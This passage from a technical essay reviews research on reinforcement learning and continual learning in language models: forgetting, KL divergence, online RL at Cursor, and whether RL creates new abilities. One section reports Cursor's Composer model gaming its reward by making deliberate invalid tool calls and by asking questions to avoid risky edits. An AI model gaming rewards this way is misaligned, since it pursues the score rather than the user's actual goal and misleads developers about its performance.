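SFT improved both models' instruction following more, but it also caused much more forgetting. Models trained with plain REINFORCE learned less than those trained with GRPO in every case. They also forgot very little, except that Llama lost 7.7 points after training on instructions.

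### Staying close to the old model

Shenfeld and his co-authors explain the difference by how far training moves a model from where it started. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ over the possible answers $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and large when $Q$ gives a very low probability to answers that are common under $P$. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ usually changes the result.

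Suppose the old model sees a picture of a 4 and divides its probability among three answers. The table compares two ways of training it to give an even digit 99% of the time.

| | "4" | "8" | "9" | KL from old model to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0 |
| Trained on its own correct answers | 0.825 | 0.165 | 0.010 | 1.18 |
| Trained on the label "8" every time | 0.005 | 0.985 | 0.010 | 3.55 |

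The two new models do equally well on the task. But if we sample answers from the old model and keep the correct ones, "4" turns up five times as often as "8", and training on these answers preserves that preference. Labels from another source can train the model to give any correct answer, including one the old model almost never gave.

On-policy RL, which trains on the current model's own outputs, works roughly like the second row. For a simplified case with pass-or-fail rewards, *RL's Razor* proves that policy gradients converge on the policy closest to the starting model among all those that always succeed. The proof measures closeness by the divergence from the new model to the old, but the divergence from old to new predicted forgetting best. The difference was small in the digit experiment, where new-to-old divergence accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting and old-to-new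 for 96%. The best measure of change in the weights accounted for only 58%. For the language models, old-to-new divergence accounted for 71%.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In the digit task, the researchers calculated which correct labels would keep the trained network closest to the original. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, so RL protects old abilities only through its tendency to stay close to the original network. On the chemistry questions, they compared four training methods, two that used the model's own answers and two that used answers from elsewhere. One method in each pair also used wrong answers. Training on the model's own answers reduced forgetting, while including wrong answers made little difference.

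The model's answers can be slightly out of date without causing much forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that SFT caused a lot of forgetting when it used answers collected once from the original model, but little or none when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the training questions. This matters for a model that learns while in use, because its training data will always be slightly out of date.

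Their results also cast some doubt on whether KL divergence predicts forgetting in general. Across their smaller models, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on general knowledge, SFT on its own original answers led to a smaller KL divergence from the starting model than SFT on the larger model's answers (39 against 48), but more forgetting (35 points against 29).

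RL is the more conservative method, which may seem odd because researchers usually expect its objective to concentrate on one kind of answer and abandon the rest. SFT minimises the divergence from the target to the model, while RL with a drift penalty minimises the divergence from the model to the target. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that, in practice, SFT trains on samples from the target and RL trains on samples from the model itself.

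Chen and colleagues simulated both versions with bell curves. When the model was a single curve, it had to leave its old position to reach the new one, and RL forgot slightly more than SFT. When the model had one curve for old knowledge and another nearer the new task, RL moved the second and left the first mostly alone, while SFT drew probability away from the first. A pretrained language model is probably more like the second case. But when the researchers placed the new task farther away, RL began to forget as well.

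### When RL does forget

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, gave RL a harder test. They trained models that read images and text on five tasks in a row: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets that were unfamiliar to the models, because some earlier studies had used data released years before the model, so the model might have seen it in pretraining. The table shows average accuracy for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The last column covers separate benchmarks, on which the model averaged 59.5% before this training.

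| Method | Just after learning each task (%) | After all five tasks (%) | Separate benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

GRPO lost about half as much as SFT on the five tasks, and GSPO about 60% as much. These results support the 2025 studies' finding that RL forgets less than SFT, but not that it forgets almost nothing. A loss of 11 to 14 points over five tasks would be serious for an agent that had to learn hundreds.

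Luo and colleagues argue that the important divergence is the one on old tasks. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, they prove that the average reward on an old task can change by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,D},$$

where $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in an answer and $D$ is the average divergence per token, measured on that task's questions. With $H = 500$ and $D = 0.0001$, the limit is about 16 percentage points. GRPO's usual drift penalty measures the divergence only on the new task, so a model can satisfy it and still change a great deal elsewhere.

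Adding the penalty to GRPO made the 4-billion-parameter model learn slightly less, but raised its final accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2%. Luo and colleagues say the benefit was inconsistent across three model sizes. They also say *RL's Razor* credits the penalty with some of RL's resistance to forgetting, but that study trained without the penalty, and its argument is about on-policy data. Chen and colleagues also found that removing the penalty usually made little difference.

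The penalty seems to matter more in some other settings. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 project called Video PreTraining, in which RL made initial progress and then collapsed when the researchers removed the penalty. The researchers attributed the collapse to catastrophic forgetting.

*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when robot models learned one task after another by RL. This required a large pretrained model, on-policy data and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. When any one of the three was missing, the models forgot catastrophically.

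Luo and colleagues' own method, CPO (Continual Policy Optimization), protects weights that were important for earlier tasks. After each task, it marks the weights that changed most and penalises later changes to them. It stores no data from earlier tasks and adds little computation. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%, so it matters which weights are protected.

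However, the set of protected weights can only grow. If each task protected a random 1% of the weights, 100 tasks would protect about 63% of them. The penalty still allows protected weights to change, but protecting old abilities might eventually make new ones hard to learn, and five tasks are too few to show whether this happens.

### Learning new skills and facts without a reward

On-policy training can also work without a reward. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), which is related to the self-distillation method described earlier. The model writes its own answer, and training moves each token's probabilities towards those the same model would give if it were also given an expert's example.

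The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on chemistry, tool use and medicine, one after another. With SFT, performance on each skill fell soon after training moved to the next. With SDFT, the model learned all three and kept them.

They also taught the model about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended. They generated questions and answers from Wikipedia articles totaling about 200,000 tokens. SDFT got 89% of test answers completely right, compared with 80% for SFT and 9% for ordinary next-token training on the articles. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SDFT scored 98% and SFT 80%. A model that always had the correct article in its context scored 91% on the first test and 100% on the indirect questions.

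SDFT could therefore move facts about a company's systems from documents into the weights, which training on a pass-or-fail reward does very slowly. Someone still has to turn the documents into suitable training questions, or train a model to do so.

SDFT needed about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took four times as long. It did worse than SFT on a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak at using examples to teach itself well. The student also picked up odd habits, such as starting answers with "Based on the text..." when it had been given no text. Some forgetting remained, and Adhinarta and colleagues found much larger losses on other subjects when they tested the similar method described earlier. Training a model on its own answers therefore doesn't guarantee that it will keep its old abilities.

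### A model that learns from its users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, already uses RL on a model that people are working with. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

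$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should make one only when $p$ is above 25%.

Cursor's Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases a new version, collects people's responses to it, and uses them for the next update. In September 2025, this cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, which was short enough to keep the data close to on-policy. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. The main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, since $0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$.

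By March 2026 Cursor was applying a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can release an improved version every five hours. Each round turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates all the weights, and tests the new model before release. These tests can catch forgetting if they cover the affected ability.

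Edits from the new version of Composer stayed in people's code 2.28% more often than edits from the previous version. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These gains on a product already in use are modest, and Cursor measured them itself, but they show that token-level RL can improve a language model through live experience.

Cursor still trains models in simulated environments. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how the company trained its later model, Composer 2.5, with RL in a simulation that matched its own software. Cursor rewarded the model for success, brevity and elegance, and also gave it text feedback about mistakes such as incorrect tool calls.

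### One shared model or one agent's experience

Cursor's system meets Abel and colleagues' definition of a continual learner if its updates never settle. But Cursor trains a single model on many people's responses and gives that model to everyone. A programmer who corrects it on Monday contributes one example to a very large batch, and the model may well make the same mistake in her project on Tuesday.

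An agent that learned from its own work would have far less data. A programmer might see 200 suggestions a day and accept about a quarter of them. If a change in the model's behaviour raised acceptance by two percentage points, it would take about 1,900 suggestions, or more than nine days of work, for the effect to be as large as the statistical error. Tab receives more requests than that every second. Pooling data across users helps with patterns that many of them share, but not with one team's private conventions.

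Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would be somewhere in between. Developers could also give each customer a small set of LoRA weights. Self-distillation might help too, because one written correction can contain much more information than a rejection. But nobody has published results showing a language-model agent that updates its own weights through months of a single job, keeps its earlier skills and continues to improve.

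Pooling also gives every copy of the model what any copy has helped to teach it, an advantage that human learning lacks. A company may not need each copy to learn alone if the shared model improves quickly enough. But this depends on users letting their data leave their systems, and on the lessons being useful to other people.

### Where would the rewards come from?

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* that companies waste feedback by freezing their models. They call a deployment *measurable* if a reward signal remains available and the agent has too little capacity, time or data to find the best policy. They add that the world will keep changing through the agent's own actions, outside events, new goals and situations that nobody anticipated. They therefore treat such a deployment as a continual RL problem, as Abel and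 colleagues define it.

Besides Tab, their examples include the ride-sharing company Lyft, which in 2021 began using online RL to match drivers with passengers. The system kept learning from the results and brought in more than \$30 million in extra revenue a year. Lyft's agent could observe whether a ride took place, so its results were much easier to score than those of most office work.

Behdin and colleagues say their argument applies only where a reward exists and people can trust it. A robot vacuum cleaner in a factory can have sensors to score everything it does, but at home it gets little feedback. If the reward is delayed, an agent may be able to learn a value function that predicts it in the meantime. If there is no reward, they say, the agent can't learn by RL. The letter of condolence mentioned earlier is an example.

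Even frequent feedback may be unreliable. Behdin and colleagues list click-through rates and acceptance of suggestions as reliable signals, but people also click on misleading headlines and accept code with hidden bugs. Cursor's Composer model learned to exploit its reward in two ways. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid the penalty by making an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

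Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users want results, and that each case of cheating works like a bug report. Their argument is fair when users notice the problem quickly, but weaker when a mistake appears months later or the model has learned to please the user instead of doing the job well.

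Some products already have enough trustworthy rewards for continual RL, but an AI working as a general employee would not. Self-distillation from comments and examples could extend learning to jobs without a clear score. But SDFT's results come from expert examples, and the paper leaves learning from ordinary user conversations to future work.

### Why teach skills in advance?

AI companies were spending money on RL to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. In December 2025 Patel argued that there is no point in building these skills in beforehand if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't.

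Later learning can depend heavily on earlier training, which the first half of the dilemma leaves out. SDFT beat SFT by four points on a 7-billion-parameter model and by seven on a 14-billion-parameter model, but did worse than SFT on a 3-billion-parameter model. A model had to be good enough at using examples before it could teach itself from them. *Connect the Dots* used RL before deployment to train the ability to take useful notes. Companies also have customers to serve now, and teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy discover it separately.

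Patel's point is stronger for narrow skills. If a model could learn an unfamiliar accounting program in an afternoon, a company would have little reason to build a training environment for that program. Heavy spending on such environments suggests that developers either don't expect this ability soon or want to earn money before it arrives. The spending isn't evidence about the limits of RL.

### Can a model learn from its own output?

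Many jobs offer too little outside feedback for constant training. Developers could fine-tune a model on its own output instead, but Byrnes objects that the model would gain nothing new. This is mathematically true of the simplest form of self-training, in which a model samples answers and training makes all of them more likely. The updates average to zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't bias RL, so repeated training can make the model drift without teaching it anything.

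The result changes if something selects among the model's answers. GRPO also trains a model on its own output, but the reward adds information about which answers worked. That information comes from users in Cursor's case and from the expert's example in SDFT. Neither is a closed loop, so Byrnes's objection in this form doesn't apply to them.

A model could also select which answers to reinforce by itself, for example by picking the one it gives most often. Suppose it answers a yes-or-no question nine times, independently. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right 73% of the time, so training on it helps. If each answer has a 40% chance, the majority will be right 27% of the time, and training on it will usually make the model more likely to repeat a mistake.

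Self-training can also teach a model to give immediately a result that it might once have needed 10,000 tokens to work out. The result was already implicit in what the model knew, but having it in the weights could free the model to take a further step. Similarly, AlphaZero trained its network to choose moves that it had previously found only by searching. But the rules of the game determined who had won, which kept AlphaZero's errors from building up.

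Language models have comparable checks for formal proofs and many programs. A group of them could work on mathematics in isolation for a long time and still find out which of their ideas were wrong. In history or medicine, they would eventually need outside documents or experiments, because they could all agree on the same mistake.

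## Does reinforcement learning create new abilities or select existing ones?

A checker can identify a model's wrong ideas, but it can't supply ideas the model never has. Step 5 of the argument is that RL only selects among abilities the model gained in pretraining, because it never directly reinforces a step the model never tries. If that were true, a continually learning model would improve as its best existing strategies became more common, then stop improving.

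In practice, "never" means too rarely to matter. If a useful answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled, it appears in only about one of every 16,000 batches of 64.

Training on the answers a model samples also changes weights it uses for other answers, so an answer it has never written can become more likely. Suppose a problem needs two tricks and the model tries each 1% of the time, independently. It will use both in one attempt out of 10,000. If training on easier problems first raises each rate to 90%, and the model carries the tricks over to the harder problem, it will use both in 81% of attempts. The dispute is largely about how often models carry tricks over in this way.

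### Counting the problems a model can solve

Researchers usually measure a model's range with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Researchers don't know $p$, so they sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the sample include a correct one:

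$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@5 is $1-56/252$, or 78%.

Suppose a base model (the model before RL) has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each problem in a test. After RL, the model always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model (%) | Trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 70 |
| 60 | 70.2 | 70 |
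| 256 | 99.4 | 70 |

The trained model is far more useful to anyone who wants a single answer. But it can no longer solve the 30% of problems that the base model could occasionally solve, and more RL on those problems can't easily restore that ability because there are no successes to reinforce.

### Where the curves cross

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports such crossings in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each ($k = 128$).

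They also tracked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model during GRPO training. The table gives its scores on its training problems and on similar problems held back for testing.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Training problems, pass@256 (%) | New problems, pass@1 (%) | New problems, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
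| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

During the last 300 steps, single-attempt accuracy rose 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, and pass@256 on the new problems fell by more than 4 points. By then, training was mostly improving performance on problems the model had already practised.

The trained models' solutions also seem to come from the base models. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once. Its base model solved those 19 and four more. On two problems that Yue and colleagues examined closely, the base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers.

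One objection is that base models may do better at large $k$ by guessing. The examination's answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. RL makes a model's final answers less varied, so it makes fewer lucky guesses. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning behind its correct answers to six examination problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one valid chain of thought for five of the six. The curves also crossed in programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. Guessing may therefore explain part of the base models' advantage at very large $k$, but not all of it.

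The crossings aren't universal either. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on an easier set of 500 problems, and the six resulting models scored 96.4% to 97.4% at $k = 256$, compared with 96.2% for the base model. These differences are tiny, but they count against the idea that RL inevitably narrows a model's range.

With different training, the network could also have solved more problems. A similar model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning beat its own base model at every $k$ tested.

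### Training for longer

ProRL (2025) tried to expand the range of problems a 1.5-billion-parameter model could solve by training it with RL for much longer. It used a version of GRPO that penalized drift from a reference model, and it periodically replaced that reference model. ProRL argued that RL can teach a model to solve new problems, especially in areas that pretraining covered poorly.

Four of the ProRL researchers also worked on *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which compared which questions the model solved before and after ProRL training. Each model had up to 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the benchmark. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Both models solved another 2,388.

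Some of this turnover is due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, it has only a 63% chance of solving it at least once in any given 8,192 attempts. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

The results varied by task. On a difficult graph-colouring task, the first version of ProRL was right 96% of the time with one attempt and the base model 12%, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%. On three other puzzle tasks, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested. So longer RL can extend the range of problems a model can solve on some tasks, but it reduced the total number of questions that this model could solve.

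Wu and colleagues also trained one base model on the same problems in two ways. SFT on worked solutions maintained or increased pass@256 on all six benchmarks, while RL reduced it on four. On one benchmark, the RL model scored 41% with one attempt and 55% with 256, compared with 36% and 67% for the SFT model. The comparison isn't quite even, because the worked solutions gave the SFT model information that the RL model had to discover by trial and error.

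*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@k to find problems near or beyond the model's limit, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies RL. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. RL can therefore improve a model past the base model's measured range when the model first gets outside help with harder problems. An agent at work might get that help from a colleague or a manual.

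### Why successful strategies disappear

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of the gains and losses from reinforcement learning. They treat planning as finding a route through a network of points. Given the start and destination, the model writes the route one point at a time.

If a valid route earns 1 and an invalid one earns 0, policy gradient training is provably the same as supervised training on the model's own correct routes. RL still has an advantage over training on a fixed set of examples, because as the model improves, it finds correct routes that the original data didn't contain, and later updates train on those too. But the variety of its routes keeps falling, even after it gets every training problem right.

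The formula from the earlier example with tokens A and B shows one reason. Suppose a model takes valid route A 30% of the time, valid route B 10% of the time, and an invalid route otherwise. Its average reward is 0.4, and the gradients on the logits of the two valid routes are

$$0.3\times(1-0.4)=0.18 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1\times(1-0.4)=0.06.$$

If two routes, A and B, deserve equal credit but the model takes A three times as often, A is reinforced three times as much. This widens the gap in how often the model takes each route. If a later task blocks A, the model may hardly ever try B.

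In Wang and colleagues' setting, the average update is zero once every answer is right. Random sampling still moves the probabilities, however, and a route that becomes rare has few chances to recover. GRPO makes no update when every answer is right, so it should avoid this last part of the collapse.

It isn't clear how best to preserve variety. In Wang and colleagues' theory, a drift penalty preserves it but somewhat lowers accuracy. But when Yue and colleagues added a small penalty to GRPO, pass@128 fell sharply and pass@1 hardly changed. Wang and colleagues also studied Q-learning, which learns a value for each possible next step. In theory, it can keep several good routes and learn from old data, but it needed rewards for individual steps to work properly. Those rewards are easy to give on a network of points, where a program can check every move, but much harder to give for a chain of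 thought. Their main experiments also used a single-layer transformer.

### How much selection can achieve

Tsilivis and colleagues' parity experiments show that a model can improve greatly by selecting a method it already has. In the main task, the model had to say whether a string of 50 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. A quarter of the training examples worked through the string one bit at a time, and the rest gave only the answer. After training on more than 10 million examples with next-token prediction alone, the model was still right only about 50% of the time when it always wrote its most likely next token. RL then quickly raised its accuracy to 100%, as long as pretraining had lasted long enough.

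The pretrained model had learned to work through the bits, but it did so only a quarter of the time, the same share as in its training data. Suppose it answers 200 questions. It works through 50 and gets them all right. It answers the other 150 immediately and gets 75 right by luck. If it then trains on the 125 correct answers, worked answers rise from 25% of its output to 40%. In this idealised calculation, the odds of a worked answer double with every round.

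Once worked answers make up more than a third of the model's output, they outnumber the half of immediate answers that happen to begin with the same token. After that token, the model is then more likely to continue with the working than to stop. One round is enough to reach this point in this example, and nine would be enough if only one training example in 1,000 showed the working.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that this training recipe works efficiently unless worked examples become exponentially rarer as the strings get longer. They argue that it is reasonable to assume internet text contains correct demonstrations of even very difficult tasks, though perhaps few. So step 5 can correctly describe how RL works even when RL takes a model from guessing to perfect accuracy.

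### Combining known skills

A model that could recombine its skills would have many more strategies to select from. With 24 known functions, there are about 8 million ways to apply five in a row, and the pretraining data doesn't need to include an example of each.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen et al., 2025) tested this with invented functions that transform strings. For example, if one function reverses a string and another writes it twice, applying both to "abc" gives "cbacba". Through RL, a model that already knew the individual functions learned to apply combinations it had never seen, including longer ones than those in its RL training. The ability also carried over to a different task if the model knew that task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

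*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines numbers to reach a target. Given 8, 2 and 3, a player can make 7 with 8/2 + 3. The researchers removed every puzzle with this solution pattern from the training data, along with the four-number patterns built from it. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model still learned to use the missing patterns, first with three numbers and then with four. The base model could already write expressions of this form, and it learned from RL when to use them. Before RL, it very rarely used them on the right puzzles, even with 512 times the training budget.

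These results are hard to explain if RL only selects among whole answers the model could already produce. It is less clear how much a model must already know for RL to work. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of calculations in which each result feeds into the next. If the supervised examples included two-part chains, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. If they included no chains, RL did not improve performance, even though the model could do every calculation separately. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

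A possible explanation is that passing a result from one function to the next is a skill in itself. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) calls this skill routing and treats it separately from the functions. A pretrained model may already have learned routing from other text. RL would then seem to have created composition from nothing.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also finds that RL can build new reasoning strategies only when the model has enough of the basic skills. It recommends teaching those skills first, then using RL to teach the model to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practising individual skills may not prepare a model for tasks that combine them, whereas RL on combined tasks also improves the individual skills. This is a reason to reward an agent that learns as it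 works for complete tasks as well as individual tool calls.

### When the strategy has to change

RL has done much worse when a problem needs a different kind of strategy. *OMEGA* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. RL raised its accuracy on problems about rotating polygons by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%. But on problems that called for a new approach, its accuracy mostly stayed near zero. On one matrix task, the base model had done unusually well on unfamiliar problems, and RL made it worse at them.

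*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found the same limit in programming. A model learned to write simulations of moving objects, with features such as gravity or a moving box taught separately. After RL, it passed all tests on 60% to 70% of problems that combined these features in ways it hadn't seen, up from almost none. It still scored near zero when the objects had to behave in a qualitatively new way, such as following a path that repeats perfectly.

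*OMEGA* had found a much weaker ability to combine skills. *RL Grokking Recipe* attributes the difference to how easily the parts combine. A programmer can often merge two pieces of a simulation directly, while a mathematics problem may need a new idea to connect two familiar methods.

### Rewards during pretraining

In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) suspect that the order of training limits what RL can achieve. A model that first learns to predict text may pick up superficial patterns that it can't escape during later RL. They cite DeepMind's Go programs as a precedent. AlphaZero started from random play and surpassed AlphaGo, which had learned from human games before it used RL.

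DeepMind changed several other things between the two programs, so Han and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on a small 9×9 board. An agent trained by RL from scratch won every game against one that only imitated top players. It won 66% of games against agents trained by imitation and then RL with a loose drift penalty, and 92% against those with a strict one.

The penalty's large effect suggests that it caused much of the damage. Han and colleagues accept that without it, and with unlimited training, both methods could reach the same policy. They say that developers generally can't drop the penalty for language models, because the models start writing gibberish that still earns rewards. That is too pessimistic where a program checks the answers, since Yue and colleagues trained without a penalty and their models gave many more correct answers.

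The size of a language model's vocabulary is also an obstacle to this proposal. If a reward depends on ten particular tokens from a vocabulary of 40,000, choosing tokens at random will earn it about once in $10^{46}$ attempts. With a vocabulary of ten symbols, the chance is one in $10^{10}$. Han and colleagues therefore suggest starting with artificial tasks that use few symbols, then gradually making them harder and adding more of the vocabulary. They also suggest storing facts in a separate memory. They didn't train a language model from scratch this way.

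Han and colleagues also tested language models on simple tasks in two obscure programming languages. OpenAI's o1, which had more RL for reasoning than the others, did best overall, but in one language it sorted five items correctly only 1% of the time. These are old models, and the result is consistent with either too much imitation or too little RL. If they are right that imitation comes too early, the problem is in pretraining and the remedy is to use rewards from the start. RL on tokens could be part of that remedy.

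### New solutions and new concepts

A new solution answers a particular question in a way the model hasn't seen before. A new concept changes which questions someone can ask and makes a whole class of them easier to answer, as the eigenvector did in the linear algebra thought experiment. The string, Countdown and simulation experiments show that RL can help a model find new solutions, but not that it can form new concepts, because the model already had the functions or arithmetic operations it needed.

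Unsolved problems are a useful test because the pretraining data can't contain their answers. By 2026 language models had solved some open mathematics problems, including some posed by Paul Erdős. These successes rule out simple recall of a known proof, but a new proof can consist entirely of known methods. To find out what RL contributed, researchers would also have to give the base model the same problems and a comparable number of attempts.

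Developers can also run RL on a single hard problem while trying to solve it. A pass-or-fail reward doesn't help here, because the model learns nothing until its first success, and by then it has solved the problem. Training needs either related problems that the model can already solve or a score that shows partial progress. For the hardest Olympiad problems, AlphaProof, the formal-proof system, created variations of each problem and trained on its proofs of those variations until it could prove the original.

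The usual RL objective suits this kind of search poorly because it maximises the average score, while the search needs only one excellent result. Suppose one strategy always scores 0.90, while another averages 0.50 but beats the record of 1.00 in one attempt out of 100. Ordinary RL favours the first, but the second is better for finding a single record-breaking answer, since it has a 63% chance of producing one within 100 attempts. Diversity collapse is therefore especially harmful in this kind of search.

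In this kind of training, selection can also produce new solutions. RL reinforces only what the model tries, but each update changes what it tries next, so a series of small selections can reach an answer the original model would almost never have written. Step 5 is wrong if it means that RL can't do this.

The view that reinforcement learning only selects existing abilities remains plausible for new concepts. None of these experiments shows a language model forming a concept through RL and then using it to understand a new field. *OMEGA* and *RL Grokking Recipe* come closest to testing this, and both found scores near zero. But *OMEGA* used a fairly small model and *RL Grokking Recipe* trained for only 300 steps, so these results are weak evidence about what larger models could learn from much longer experience.

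## What experiments would decide the question?

Experiments need to separate the claim that token-level RL can't produce a continual learner from the claim that it would need too much compute to do so. One clear success would refute the first claim. A near-zero score can only support the second, because it shows what happened with one model and one amount of training, and a larger model or more training might have worked.

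Researchers could get such a success by teaching a model a field that its training left out, by training it on records of only the early part of a learner's progress, or by leaving an agent in one job for months. Comparing units of credit assignment, or varying how readable the chain of thought is, can only show the drawbacks of a choice.

### A field the model has never seen

Developers could run Byrnes's linear algebra thought experiment for real. They would teach the missing subject to four copies of the model in different ways:

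| Copy | Textbooks | Changes to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Context only | In the context, with room for notes | None |
| RL only | None | RL on exercises with checkable answers |
| Both | In the context, with room for notes | RL on the same exercises |
| Text training | Used as training data | Next-token prediction |

All four would then answer new questions that combine concepts from several chapters. The text-trained copy is a control. If it did as well as the copy with both books and RL, the benefit would come from changing the weights, not from the reward.

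To test the optimists' view fairly, developers should first use RL to train the context-only copy to learn from textbooks in other fields. They should also check that it can use a textbook at all, for example by giving it a book of ordinary arithmetic with every term renamed. If it fails on that book, its failure on linear algebra would not be evidence about whether it can learn new concepts.

Byrnes predicts that the context-only copy will fail on the hard questions, while Alex thinks a near-future model might succeed. If RL only selects existing abilities, the RL-only copy should fail, and the copy with both should do no better than text training alone. If the copy with both clearly beat the others on questions from the last chapters, the experiment would be the first to show that RL had helped a model form concepts.

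If the model succeeded, a sceptic could say that some linear algebra had remained in its training data. This objection is serious because texts on statistics, physics and computer graphics are full of linear algebra. Excluding everything written after a certain date is easier than excluding a subject.

### Models that stop at a date

Several teams have trained language models only on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces a family of Polish models and describes two of the larger English-language projects, Ranke-4B and TypewriterLM. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a bigger one in *Introducing talkie*, and Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) present a much smaller one in *TimeCapsule*.

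| Model | Text it learned from | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1800–1875 | 1.2 | – |
| TypewriterLM | Before 1913 | 7.24 | 54 |
| Ranke-4B | Up to various dates from 1913 to 1946 | 4 | 80 |
| talkie | Before 1931 | 13 | 260 |

None of these is ideal for linear algebra, because mathematicians were already writing about matrices in the 1850s. Computer programming is a better subject. Levine and colleagues tried a small version of the context-only test with it, showing their models a few Python functions and asking for new ones, with 100 attempts allowed per problem. The models did far worse than modern models of the same design but improved slowly as they got larger.

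Every correct answer was either a simple one-line program or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model could also find a one-character change by luck with 100 attempts.

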